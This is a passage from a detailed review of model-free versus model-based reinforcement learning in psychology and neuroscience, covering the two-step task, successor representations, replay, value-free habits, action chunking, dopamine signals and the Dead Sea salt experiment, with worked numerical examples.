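*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* is their informal account of how they came to this idea by accident. They had designed a two-step task to study habits and found that rewards sometimes had a negative effect, which neither algorithm could explain. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. The evidence of model-free learning then disappeared.

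In a poster with the same title, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) describe two versions of the story, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, which they gave to 45 people in total. They also simulate planners with mistaken beliefs. One planner learns more from common transitions than from rare ones, as a person might if they thought rare transitions were glitches.

This planner looks partly model-free because it learns more after common transitions than after rare ones. Suppose again that both screens start with a value of 0.5. After a common transition from A to the pink screen, the planner moves the pink screen's value halfway to the result, so a win raises it to 0.75 and makes *Q*(A) 0.10 higher than *Q*(B). After a rare transition from A to the blue screen, it moves the blue screen's value only a tenth of the way, so a win raises it to 0.55 and makes *Q*(B) only 0.02 higher than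 *Q*(A). Averaged over equal numbers of common and rare transitions, a win favours repeating A by 0.04, and a loss favours switching by the same amount. A researcher would see this overall effect of reward and conclude that the planner was partly model-free, although it stores no value for A or B.

The experiments with stories suggest that misunderstanding explains much of the model-free pattern, but perhaps not all of it. *Active inference and the two-step task* reanalysed the carpet and spaceship data and found a comparatively small effect of reward and a stronger effect of the interaction between reward and transition. A new group of 59 students did the carpet version with the same instructions and again showed a mixture of the model-free and model-based patterns. Excluding the students who answered questions about the rules incorrectly made no real difference. Better instructions may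 therefore make people more model-based without removing every model-free influence.

### The successor representation

Even without misunderstandings, a learner may store something between a single value and a full model. One example is the successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993. For each state, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards. To find a state's value, it multiplies these expected visits by the current reward in each state and adds up the results:

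*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′)

*M*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of visits to state *s*′ that the learner expects after starting in state *s*, with later visits usually counting for less. *R*(*s*′) is the current reward in *s*′.

Suppose a rat uses the successor representation, and pressing a lever takes it into room A, which leads to a pellet worth 1. After some practice, the rat expects one visit to room A and one pellet after pressing. Room A has no reward of its own, so the value of pressing is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. If the pellet becomes worthless, the rat replaces the pellet's reward with 0, and the value of pressing immediately falls to 0. The rat therefore passes a devaluation test without searching through a tree of possibilities.

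Now suppose that the pellet keeps its value but room A starts to lead to an empty room. The experimenter puts the rat straight into room A, so it discovers the change without pressing the lever. The rat corrects its expectations for room A. But its list for the lever is stored separately and still includes a pellet, so the value of pressing stays at 1. A planner would combine the facts that the lever leads to room A and that room A now leads to an empty room, and would give pressing a value of 0.

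| Learner | Value of pressing after the pellet loses its value | Value of pressing after room A leads to an empty room |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 1 | 1 |
| Successor representation | 0 | 1 |
| Step-by-step planning | 0 | 0 |

The list for the lever is like a cached value in that the rat can correct it only by pressing again, but it summarises states rather than rewards. The standard devaluation test changes only the value of the outcome, so it cannot distinguish a successor representation from planning. A two-step task with one option on each screen cannot distinguish them either, because both learners do the same sum. A learner with a successor representation expects, say, 0.7 visits to the pink screen and 0.3 to the blue one after choosing A, and multiplies these numbers by the screens' current values, as a planner would. An experimenter has to change where a later state leads to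 tell the two apart.

### Replay and the four revaluation experiments

Brain scans taken during the 2011 experiment gave another reason to doubt that the two systems are separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, had seemed to reflect a purely model-free prediction error. Daw and colleagues found that it also reflected model-based predictions, more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based.

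A learner can produce such a mixture by using a model to train its cached values. Richard Sutton proposed a design that does this, called Dyna, in 1990. A Dyna learner chooses by looking up cached values, as a simple model-free learner does. Between choices, it recalls a state and an action, uses its model to predict what would follow, and updates the cached value as if this had really happened. In the last example, a Dyna rat that had found room A to be useless could replay pressing the lever. Its model would predict room A, which now has a value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first replay would lower the value of pressing from 1 to 0.5, and the second would lower it to 0.25. How well the rat adapts depends on how much time it has for replay before it next sees the lever.

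Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), looked for signs of this process in people. Their experiments had four phases. Participants first learned that choosing picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one. They then chose between A and B for money and found that A paid two cents and B one. In the third phase, they started on the green or blue screen and learned that the options paid one or two cents on green and 10 or 25 cents on blue. Finally, they chose between A and B again without seeing what they earned. Only the payments for A and B themselves counted in this phase, so A was still the better choice.

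A purely model-free learner should keep choosing A because it never experienced B followed by the large payments on the blue screen. A planner who understands the last phase should also choose A. But participants who replayed the task during the third phase would tend to choose B, because the large payments would have raised its cached value.

In the first experiment, with 119 students, some had to count high-pitched tones during the third phase, which should leave less capacity for replay. Both groups chose B about 11% or 12% of the time in the second phase. In the last phase, this rose to 56% for students who had not counted tones and 41% for those who had.

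The second experiment varied the length of the third phase for 172 students. With 30 trials, counting tones again weakened the shift: students who counted chose B 33% of the time, compared with 53% for those who didn't. With 50 trials the difference disappeared, as expected if more trials gave more chances for replay. The students who counted tones still learned the payments less well, so poor learning in the third phase doesn't by itself explain the results.

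In the third experiment, 106 students all counted tones, and half then rested for three minutes while listening to piano music. Those who rested chose B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. This is the most distinctive evidence for replay, because resting gave the students no new information. However, the statistic that Gershman and colleagues report for this comparison implies 119 participants, so it may contain a misprint.

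The fourth experiment had two parts, with 40 and 92 students, and moved the counting to the last phase. If students were planning when they made their final choices, counting should have interfered, but it made no significant difference in either part. In the second part, the instructions also stated that the payments did not depend on later choices, but students still chose B nearly half the time.

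Replay would explain all four results, but so might a misunderstanding of the task. Participants had learned at the start that their first choices should take later payments into account. Some may have planned two steps ahead during the third phase or the rest period, and then remembered their decision. Gershman and colleagues accept that people may have planned with a wrong model, and do not claim to have ruled out every theory in which two systems compete. They also cite recordings from resting rats in which cells that represent places fire in sequence, as if the rat were retracing a route. These recordings suggest that the brain is capable of replay, but do not show that participants used it in this task.

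A Dyna learner is hard to classify as model-free or model-based because it chooses like a model-free learner, but its choices reflect knowledge that only a model could provide. The label depends on whether a researcher asks how it chose or how it learned.

### The case against the dichotomy

Collins and Cockburn use examples like these to argue that learning has many more than two dimensions. Researchers who place every choice on a line between model-free and model-based control will misclassify choices that come from neither. A gambler who expects to win after a run of losses follows a rule about sequences. Someone who repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss may just be remembering the last result. A standard analysis could give either of them a score for model-free or model-based control.

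They also argue that neither algorithm is a single mechanism. Model-based planning requires learning where actions lead, knowing what the outcomes are worth, keeping a goal in mind and searching for a route to it. If stress or a drug lowers someone's model-based score, any of these parts may be responsible. The two algorithms may also share some parts, since both need to divide the world into states, assign a value to a taste or a coin, and choose once the values are known.

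Model-based and model-free parts can also be combined. A planner can search two steps ahead and use a cached value for everything beyond that. A model-free learner can use a model to work out which hidden event caused a reward, then update the cached value of the right action. It can also update the value of an option it did not choose, if it knows how that option's results are related to those of the option it chose.

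Collins and Cockburn also think that some quick, simple learning comes from processes other than the dopamine system's slow adjustment of values. A model-free equation with a high learning rate can describe someone who learns from one or two trials, but that person may be using short-term memory. Collins and Cockburn cite experiments that varied how much people had to remember and found that memory and slower reward learning contributed separately.

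Collins and Cockburn want to keep reinforcement learning, which they credit with explaining much about dopamine and making theories precise enough to be proved wrong. They also think the two families of algorithms may be adequate when the only question is what information a learner uses. But they object to treating the names of those families as the names of parts of the mind. They want researchers to study the components and how each varies between people and tasks.

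Five years earlier, Akam and colleagues gave a good reason to keep the distinction for designing experiments. They agreed that the two kinds of learning are better seen as the ends of a spectrum, but thought it still mattered whether a learner predicts the next state from its action, because researchers can design tasks around that question. For instance, in *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task to test whether people can learn to plan more or less depending on the demands of their surroundings.

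Akam and colleagues also used the distinction to propose a better two-step task, in which A and B sometimes swap the screens they usually lead to. After a swap, a learner with the fixed rule of choosing A after a reward on the pink screen would usually reach the wrong screen. A planner would learn the new transitions and adjust its choices. The swaps would detect the simplest strategies that resemble planning, but not all of them. A learner using a successor representation could also adjust, because each screen comes straight after the first choice and the learner would experience every change directly.

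## Habits that store no values, from 2012

In the 2005 theory, a rat with a habit has stored an estimate of how much reward pressing the lever brings. Since 2012, several groups have proposed that habits contain no such estimate. In one proposal, an animal becomes more likely to repeat any action it takes, whether or not the action is rewarded. In another, it combines several actions into a unit and performs them without checking the results in between. Under either proposal, a rat could fail a devaluation test without having learned anything by model-free reinforcement learning.

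### Repetition without reward

The idea that repetition alone builds habits goes back to another of Thorndike's principles, the law of exercise. Its best-known modern version is *Habits without values*, which Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig published in 2019. If *H*(*s*, *a*) is the strength of the habit of taking action *a* in situation *s*, it changes as follows:

*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*x*(*a*) − *H*(*s*, *a*)]

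Here *x*(*a*) is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action, and *α* sets the speed of learning. The equation has no term for reward.

Suppose a rat can either press a lever or groom, both habits start at a strength of 0, and *α* is 0.1. Three presses in a row raise the strength of pressing to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. If the rat then grooms once, pressing falls to about 0.24 and grooming rises to 0.1. These numbers would be the same whether every press produced a pellet or none did. Over time, the strength of each habit approaches the proportion of times the rat takes that action.

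A rat that learned only in this way would have no reason to prefer the lever. The theory therefore adds a goal-directed system, which learns about rewards and chooses the lever because it brings food. Miller and colleagues stress that the habit system learns from every action, including those that the goal-directed system chose. If the rat keeps pressing the lever to get food, pressing becomes a habit, although the habit stores only the repetition and not the reward.

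The two systems share control, and the weight on the goal-directed one declines as habits grow stronger. Suppose the total support for pressing is *w* times its current value plus 1 − *w* times its habit strength. Early in training, *w* might be 0.9 and the habit strength 0.27. If devaluation then lowers the value of pressing from 1 to 0, support falls from about 0.93 to 0.03. After long training, *w* might be 0.2 and the habit strength 0.95. The same devaluation then lowers support only from 0.96 to 0.76, so the rat keeps pressing, as Adams's overtrained rats did.

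The difference between ratio and interval schedules is harder to explain. Rats press faster on ratio schedules, so the repetition rule alone would give them stronger habits, but in experiments the rats trained on ratio schedules are the ones that stay sensitive to devaluation. The theory explains this with an arbitrator that sets *w* and, as Balleine and Dezfouli describe it, responds to how strongly the outcome depends on the action. The goal-directed system therefore keeps its weight on a ratio schedule, while control passes to the habit on an interval schedule. This is close to Dickinson's explanation, and it would work equally well if the habit were a cached value.

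The repetition rule does better with rats that can choose between two levers. A rat that presses both equally often takes each action half the time, so neither habit's strength can grow much beyond 0.5. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports a simulation of such a choice with 500 extensively trained agents. Their habit strengths stayed around 0.5 because the two responses competed, and the agents chose the devalued food much less often.

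In another simulation by Miller and colleagues, action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the probabilities swapped. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit system kept favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

Karl Friston and colleagues proposed a related theory in 2016. Their simulated agent starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze, with a reward in one of the two arms and a cue at the bottom that shows which arm it is in. At first the agent checks the cue before choosing an arm. If the reward stays in the same place, the agent becomes confident enough to go straight there, which in one simulation happened at trial 18. Meanwhile, it observes its own behaviour and keeps a record of which moves it usually makes, and it can eventually choose its moves from this record alone. The record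 contains no values, so devaluing the reward does not change it.

Miller and colleagues also argue from evidence about the brain. Damage to different regions can make an animal's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, but signals of model-free and model-based value mostly appear in the same regions. These are largely the regions needed for goal-directed or Pavlovian behaviour, not those needed for habits. Miller and colleagues therefore classify both kinds of reinforcement learning as goal-directed, since both estimate future reward. Their use of the term is broader than Dickinson's, because an action that depends on a cached value would fail his test for a goal-directed action.

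### Habits as sequences of actions

Dezfouli and Balleine proposed in 2012 that a habit is a sequence of actions that practice has joined into a single unit, or chunk. In their theory, a planner compares the chunk with the other options and selects it if it leads to something worth having. The actions then follow in a fixed order, whatever each one leads to, and the planner takes over again at the end. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) gives the example of someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. They walk to the crossing, look left and step out without deciding on each action separately, and the planner takes over again when they choose from the menu.

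An overtrained rat may have formed a chunk of this kind. Between presses it goes to the food magazine, enters it, leaves and turns back to the lever. Balleine and Dezfouli argue that once these movements form a chunk, the rat no longer evaluates what happens in the middle of it, so devaluing food that arrives at that point has no effect. Devaluing the outcome of the whole chunk should still make the rat select that chunk less. In an experiment they cite, rats learned two sequences of actions. Devaluing a food did not reduce the individual actions, but it did reduce the sequence that had earned that food.

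Balleine and Dezfouli treat this result as evidence against value-free habits, because rats acting from repetition alone should have kept performing both sequences. A defender of value-free habits could reply that the goal-directed system selects the sequence and the habit only links the actions within it. The two theories would then be hard to tell apart in this experiment.

Ostlund and colleagues looked for chunks in ordinary lever pressing by recording whether rats went to the magazine straight after a press. Devaluation reduced pressing overall, but it reduced presses followed by a magazine visit less than presses alone. This suggests that some presses belonged to a chunk. But the rat eats the pellet at the end of a press and a visit, so it is not obvious why planning would leave out the pellet's value.

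The theory also offers a new explanation of choices in the two-step task. Suppose a participant presses left and then right as a chunk, passes through the less likely screen, and wins. The planner learns that left–right led to a win and selects it again, although pressing right first would be more likely to lead back to that screen. The first choice then looks model-free, even though a planner made it and the participant has no cached value for pressing left.

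Dezfouli and Balleine tested this with 15 people, who each did 270 trials. In each trial, participants pressed one of two keys to reach one of two slot machines, then pressed one of the same keys to play it. A learner that caches values stores them separately for each machine, so a win on one gives it no reason to press the same key on the other. Someone performing the two presses as a chunk has settled on the second before seeing which machine appears.

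After a win, participants who repeated their first press also tended to repeat their second, even if they had landed on the other machine. They did not do this when they had changed their first press, so they were not simply applying what they had learned about one machine to the other. The tendency appeared only when they made the second press within about 0.44 seconds, as expected if they were not stopping to choose. A statistical comparison strongly favoured models with chunks over mixtures of model-based and model-free learning.

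The result does not carry over easily to the original two-step task, where the symbols swapped sides from trial to trial, so no fixed pair of key presses could become a chunk. Dezfouli and Balleine suggest that people may have chunked choices of symbols instead. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* raises a similar difficulty about rats in a lever box, where nothing marks the start and end of a trial, so it is unclear where a chunk would begin.

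### Morris and Cushman's reply

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, noticed that the chunking explanation depends on how a task presents its rewards. In earlier versions, every win ended on the same picture of money, so someone carrying out a chunk could learn that it had won without noticing which screen they had passed through. They replaced wins and losses with scores from −5 to 5, and their final screen showed the choice that had led to it. A planner could now see where the points had come from and choose the chunk most likely to lead there again. In simulations, chunking no longer produced the model-free pattern.

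The 96 people in the first experiment were more likely overall to repeat their first choice after a higher score, as a model-free learner would be. The effect of the score also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, a sign of planning. In the second experiment, both first choices led to the same red screen on 20% of trials. A planner should ignore the score on the red screen when making the next first choice, because neither option makes that screen more likely. Yet the 197 participants were more likely to repeat their first choice after a good score there.

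Both experiments also produced evidence of chunks. After good scores, participants tended to repeat both presses together, and made the second press faster when they did. In the second experiment, these signs appeared after common transitions but not after visits to the red screen, which suggests a planner was selecting the chunks. Morris and Cushman conclude that people use both chunks and model-free values.

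Mistaken beliefs about the task could still explain the apparently model-free choices. Morris and Cushman excluded 84 people who said they had not believed the rules about the red screen, but they accept that others may have planned with a wrong model. They doubt this is the whole explanation. People make more model-free choices when they are distracted or when less money is at stake, presumably because model-free learning takes less effort. Planning with a wrong model would not obviously be easier than planning with a right one.

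The experiments are also evidence that people do not choose by repetition alone, since the repetition rule would strengthen the first choice just as much after a score of −5 as after a score of 5. But Miller and colleagues accept that people learn values in a model-free way, and deny that habits form this way. Morris and Cushman leave that question aside, and say that if model-free learning does not describe true habits, their results concern some other kind of unplanned behaviour.

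### Dopamine and repeated actions

If habits grow by repetition, the brain needs a signal for the term in square brackets in the repetition rule. This term is the action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its habits predicted that action. If a mouse turns left when the strength of turning left is 0.2, the error is 0.8. When the strength has grown to 0.9, the error is only 0.1. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* describes a model in which habits learn from an error of this kind, and the model reproduces the resistance of habits to devaluation.

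Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in mice. The mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of tones. Low tones meant water was available on one side, and high tones meant it was on the other. Mice with damage to the tail of the striatum, its rear end, learned more slowly and never became as accurate. The same was true of mice that had lost only the dopamine supply to the tail.

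Dopamine in the ventral striatum rose when the mice received water and dipped when they did not. In the tail it hardly responded to water, but rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording. To find out whether this was more than a signal of movement, Greenstreet and colleagues checked several predictions:

- The response should shrink as the mouse learns which way it will turn. It did, and changes in speed and turning angle did not account for the decline.
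- It should be smaller when the mouse makes the same movement to the same sound as last time, and it was.
- It should grow when an unfamiliar sound precedes a familiar movement. When white noise replaced one of the usual sounds, the response increased, although the noise produced no response in mice that were just exploring.
- It should not depend on reward. Unexpectedly large or small amounts of water made no significant difference.

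They then used light to release dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain as the mice chose. Over the session, the mice became biased towards the opposite side. The light did not immediately bias the choices made while it was on, so it seems to have affected learning rather than movement. Releasing dopamine when the mice found out the outcome did not produce this bias, and the mice did not seek out a place where they received the stimulation. The signal therefore strengthened a link between a sound and a movement without acting as a reward.

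The experiments also fit the idea that control of an action passes from the reward-based system to the value-free one. When Greenstreet and colleagues silenced cells in the tail of the striatum early in training, the mice chose as usual. The effect of silencing began to increase consistently once the mice chose correctly on more than 65% of trials. In a simulation, an agent with only the value-free system stayed at chance, because it kept repeating its random choices. An agent with both systems learned faster than one that learned only from reward. For control to pass to the value-free system, however, the modellers had to assume that the reward-based system gradually forgets its actions when rewards become predictable.

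This is strong evidence that the brain has a value-free teaching signal, but weaker evidence that the signal produces the habits seen in devaluation tests. Greenstreet and colleagues base that link on earlier models. The lesion experiments on habits mostly concern the outer part of the dorsal striatum. When Greenstreet and colleagues recorded from the rear of that area, just in front of the tail, they found responses to reward. Other laboratories have found movement-related signals there, which might also be action prediction errors.

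### Working memory and habit

Anne Collins had already questioned the dichotomy between model-free and model-based learning in work with Cockburn. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025), she questioned whether people learn cached values at all in some standard tasks. She reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people. In most of the data sets, participants saw between two and six pictures in random order and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. The feedback was always truthful.

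Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check which mistakes people made. Someone who learns from negative feedback should avoid the wrong key they have pressed more often. People did so when there were few pictures. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that tested that many. In two datasets, late errors even tended to be the ones people had already made more often. Models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning could not reproduce this, because even when the reinforcement-learning part ignored negative feedback, working memory still used it to avoid past mistakes.

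The best-fitting model combined working memory with a habit-like process. Working memory learns the right key at once, but it holds only a few pictures and soon forgets them. The habit-like process strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, whether the answer was right or wrong. Suppose all values and links start at one third and the learning rate is 0.1. After a wrong press, a standard model-free learner lowers its value for that key to 0.30, whereas the habit-like process raises the link to 0.40. In the fitted model, wrong answers could strengthen a link less than right ones did, but they never weakened it.

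On its own, this process would never learn the task. Collins simulated it in a simpler task with two options and uncertain rewards, and it performed at chance. When a crude working memory guided half the choices, the agent picked the better option more often, and the habit-like process came to favour that option too. Its preferences then looked much like a reinforcement learner's, so a researcher could easily confuse the two processes in most experiments with two options.

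Collins's theory resembles that of Miller and colleagues, but it replaces the goal-directed system with working memory, which need not involve planning. Other recent studies also cast doubt on slow value learning in people, but they don't imply that habits take its place. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examines a task in which people chose among four keys for 1 to 100 points. They seemed to replace the chosen key's value with the latest reward, as one would expect of working memory, instead of adjusting it gradually. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found that successful models of a large set of human choices needed several flexible memories of the past, which a single running estimate of reward cannot provide.

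Defenders of cached values can object that truthful feedback may make gradual value learning unnecessary, since one correct answer shows which response is right. Collins replies that the same model also fitted best in a version of the task where feedback was sometimes misleading, though only 34 people did it. Collins does not rule out a contribution from cached values, because a model with all three processes reproduced the pattern of errors, even though it fitted the data worse. Collins also cites experiments that tested people without feedback long after learning, when working memory could no longer help. Their choices fitted standard reinforcement learning.

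### Where cached values and habit strengths differ

A devaluation test without food cannot settle the dispute. Suppose that, after training, a rat's cached value for pressing and its habit strength are both 0.8, and that the learning rate is 0.1. Making the pellets worthless while the lever is absent changes neither number. They diverge only once the rat presses again:

| What happens next | Cached value of pressing | Habit strength of pressing |
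|---|---|---|
| The pellets lose their value while the lever is absent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The rat presses once and gets nothing | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| The rat presses once and gets a repellent pellet, worth −1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| The rat presses once and gets a better pellet, worth 2 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

A cached value changes with the reward the rat receives, while a habit strength rises with each press. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* therefore switches off all learning after training in some of its simulated devaluation tests. Any difference in pressing then has to come from what the agent had learned before the test.

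In a real rat, goal-directed control also affects behaviour. Overtrained rats soon press less when pressing delivers the devalued food. A falling cached value would explain this, but so would goal-directed control overriding a value-free habit. Balleine and Dezfouli report that when experimenters damaged or silenced the brain network for goal-directed control, rats were more likely to keep pressing even though each press delivered food they would not eat. A cached value should still have fallen with each such press, so this result favours the value-free account, unless the damage also impaired the rats' ability to learn from bad outcomes.

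## Pavlovian responses that draw on a model, from 2013

If habits contain no cached values, one part of the merged picture is wrong. It also treats Pavlovian responses as model-free, assuming that a signal attracts or repels an animal according to the rewards and punishments that have followed it. An experiment published in 2013 tested that assumption by making rats need something they had always found disgusting.

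### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three levers. One lever slid into the chamber with a sound, and then a salt solution squirted into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A second lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, followed by a squirt of sugar solution. The third lever was not a signal for either solution. The rats received the squirts regardless of what they did.

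Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever, and ignored the lever that signalled nothing.

Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been short of it. One night, the experimenters injected them with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe salt shortage. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed, so the rats could not find out how the salt solution now tasted.

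When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out.

The rats approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rats may have learned from the sugar lever that a metal lever can be attractive, but this would not explain why only their response to the salt lever changed.

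Later that day the squirts resumed. The rats showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoying the salt as on any earlier day, but the salt lever became no more attractive than it had been before the squirts resumed. Five days later, when the rats' salt levels had returned to normal, the experimenters showed them the levers again without liquid, and the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

### What a cached value would predict

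Suppose each squirt of salt is worth −1 to a healthy rat, and the rat updates a cached value for the lever with a learning rate of 0.1. After 50 squirts, the value is about −0.99. The injection gives the rat no new experience of the lever, so the value is still −0.99 when the lever next appears, and the rat should back away. Since no salt follows in the test, the value can only rise gradually towards 0, where the rat would ignore the lever. Even if a squirt now worth 1 followed every appearance of the lever, the value would not become positive until after the seventh squirt.

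The test five days later is also hard to explain with cached values. The rats' most recent squirts of strong salt had been pleasant, which should have made the lever more attractive than it was during training. Its attraction faded anyway once the rats no longer needed salt.

A rat that has stored which outcome the lever predicts, as well as how bad that outcome was, could respond to its new need. Dayan and Berridge call this knowledge of an outcome's identity the most basic expression of a model-based process. It also explains why the rats' behaviour changed towards one lever and not the others.

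The response is still Pavlovian by Mackintosh's criterion. Nibbling the lever had never produced salt, and the lever did not taste of it. Dayan and Berridge think the rats' original responses would probably have continued even if nibbling the sugar lever had reduced the sugar they received, or avoiding the salt lever had brought them more salt. Robinson and Berridge did not test this with an omission schedule.

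They looked for effects in the brains of 21 other rats by measuring Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active cells. In the part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine cells, Fos rose more than fourfold in rats that saw the salt lever while short of salt. The shortage alone had no significant effect there. Dayan and Berridge infer that dopamine, the supposed teaching signal for cached values, may also reflect model-based predictions. However, Fos is only indirect evidence of dopamine release. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* gives more direct evidence that bodily needs affect these cells. In that study, dopamine cells became less active than usual when rats tasted salt in their normal state, but much more active when the rats were short of it. The cells were responding to the taste itself, so the study does not show what they do when a rat only expects salt.

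### Crossing the two distinctions

Dayan and Berridge used the experiment to fill a gap in a two-by-two table. The table crosses Pavlovian and instrumental learning with model-based and model-free computation, and they cite a different piece of research for each cell:

| | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | The animal predicts what an action will bring and recalls how good that outcome was. Example: a rat works less for a food when full, once it has eaten that food while full. | The animal looks up a cached value for the action. Example: an overtrained rat keeps working for a food that has lost its value. |
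| Pavlovian | A signal predicts a particular outcome, and the animal's present needs affect how attractive the signal is. Example: rats short of salt approach the salt lever. | The animal looks up a cached value for the signal. Example: dopamine cells in monkeys come to respond to a signal that predicts reward. |

How an experimenter arranges rewards therefore does not determine how an animal computes their value. The overtrained rat's behavior is model-free only if habits are cached values.

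### Earlier revaluation experiments

Dayan and Berridge present the salt experiment as a vivid case of an effect psychologists had known about for decades. Peter Holland taught animals that a signal predicted a food, then paired the signal alone with illness. The animals then disliked the food, although it had been absent when they fell ill, so the signal must have brought the food to mind.

Another experiment used a variant of blocking, in which animals normally learn little about a signal added to one that already predicts food. McDannald and colleagues found that animals did learn about the added signal when the food changed to a different one of equal value. A learner that tracks only value would have no prediction error to learn from, because the new food is worth as much as the first signal predicted.

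Some Pavlovian responses do not adjust in this way. Holland and Robert Rescorla compared signals that came directly before food with signals that had only come before another signal, like Pavlov's black square before the metronome. When the food changed in value, animals immediately changed their responses to the direct signals. Their responses to the indirect signals changed less, which suggests that these signals had become linked to a response and not to the food. Instrumental actions further from the food show a similar delay in adjusting.

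A single signal can have both kinds of effect. In 2004 Holland devalued a food after long training and then presented a signal for it. The rats put their heads into the food dish less often than before, but the signal still made them work harder at the action that had earned that food.

Dayan and Berridge suggest that the persistent effect, though it looks model-free, could come from what they call defocusing. With long training, an animal's expectation may become vaguer. A signal that once predicted watermelon comes to predict something juicy and pleasant. Making the animal dislike watermelon then has little effect, because the animal no longer expects watermelon specifically. The process is still model-based, because the animal still predicts an outcome.

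They suggest that outside information could help distinguish a cached value from a blurred prediction. Someone who smells cooking in a London street may feel hungry without knowing what the food is. If they have read that street food in London is unhygienic, the smell may appeal to them less. A cached value for the smell would not change until the person had eaten the food and regretted it. If predictions can be blurred, devaluation tests are harder to interpret, because a response that persists might come from either source.

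### Where the new value comes from

Knowing that salt will follow the lever is not enough to make a rat approach the lever. The rats had also learned that strong salt was disgusting, and had never experienced it otherwise. A planner that relied on its memories of outcomes would predict salt, remember that it was disgusting, and back away. Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that, in terms of a search tree, the rats had no "leaf" for pleasant saltiness. Instrumental actions often have this limitation, which is why incentive learning is needed.

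*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* had already proposed a formula for how the body's state changes a signal's attraction. In a simplified form of that model, the attraction is

*r* + log *κ* + *γV*(*s*′)

where *r* is the learned value of the outcome that the signal predicts, and *γV*(*s*′) is the discounted value of whatever comes later. The number *κ* represents the body's present state and equals 1 if nothing has changed since training. Suppose that *r* is −1 for salt and nothing else follows. When *κ* is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the lever's attraction is −1. If a shortage of salt raises *κ* to about 7.4, its natural logarithm is 2 and the attraction becomes 1.

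The formula reproduces the change but does not explain how a brain would compute it. Dayan and Berridge also point out that the rat must apply the new *κ* to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever, so it must know which outcome each lever predicts. The formula starts from a cached value, but applying it correctly therefore requires a model.

Other theories derive the new value from the need itself. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* makes the usefulness of a food depend on the animal's physiological state, so salt can be repellent or attractive. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a standard reinforcement learning agent with an added measure of how far its body is from a healthy balance. Such rules could make salt valuable in a state the animal has never experienced, but the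 animal must still learn which signals predict salt.

Dayan and Berridge think the prediction may be quite simple. They revive Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which a signal activates some of the brain areas that respond to the outcome. The salt lever would then produce a faint version of the taste, and the rat's body would react much as it does to salt. More than 80% of the rats did show signs of enjoyment, such as licking their lips, in response to the lever alone. This kind of prediction would not require a rat to imagine a series of future events. It might not need the cortex either, since rats without a neocortex can still change their response to a learned signal when they become short of salt.

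### Devaluation in people

O'Doherty and colleagues note that researchers often treat all Pavlovian responses as habitual, although some depend more than others on the outcome's value. Pool, Pauli and colleagues (2019) showed this difference within the same people in *Behavioural evidence for parallel outcome-sensitive and outcome-insensitive Pavlovian learning systems in humans*. Their four experiments combined Pavlovian training with devaluation and used eye tracking to measure two responses. After an outcome lost its value, people's pupils reacted less to its signal, but their gaze still moved to where the outcome would appear.

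*Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* (Pool, Pauli and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 29 people in a brain scanner. Four images each predicted a video of a sweet or salty snack arriving on the left or right of the screen, and a fifth usually predicted nothing. Participants received the snacks to eat at the end of each run. They then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. In the final test, black patches hid the videos, so nobody could learn a new value by seeing the snack arrive.

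The pupil response fell more for images that predicted the devalued snack. There was no clear change in gaze, and the gaze data were nearly four times as likely if devaluation had no effect as if it had one.

Knowing where a snack will appear is part of a model, and this knowledge stays correct when the snack loses its appeal. So the gaze may have drawn on a model too, although someone who holds the merged view might call the pupil response model-based and the gaze model-free. Participants also had to report the snack's location as quickly as possible during training, so looking at the correct side helped them do the task whether or not they wanted the snack. Their gaze may therefore have been partly instrumental.

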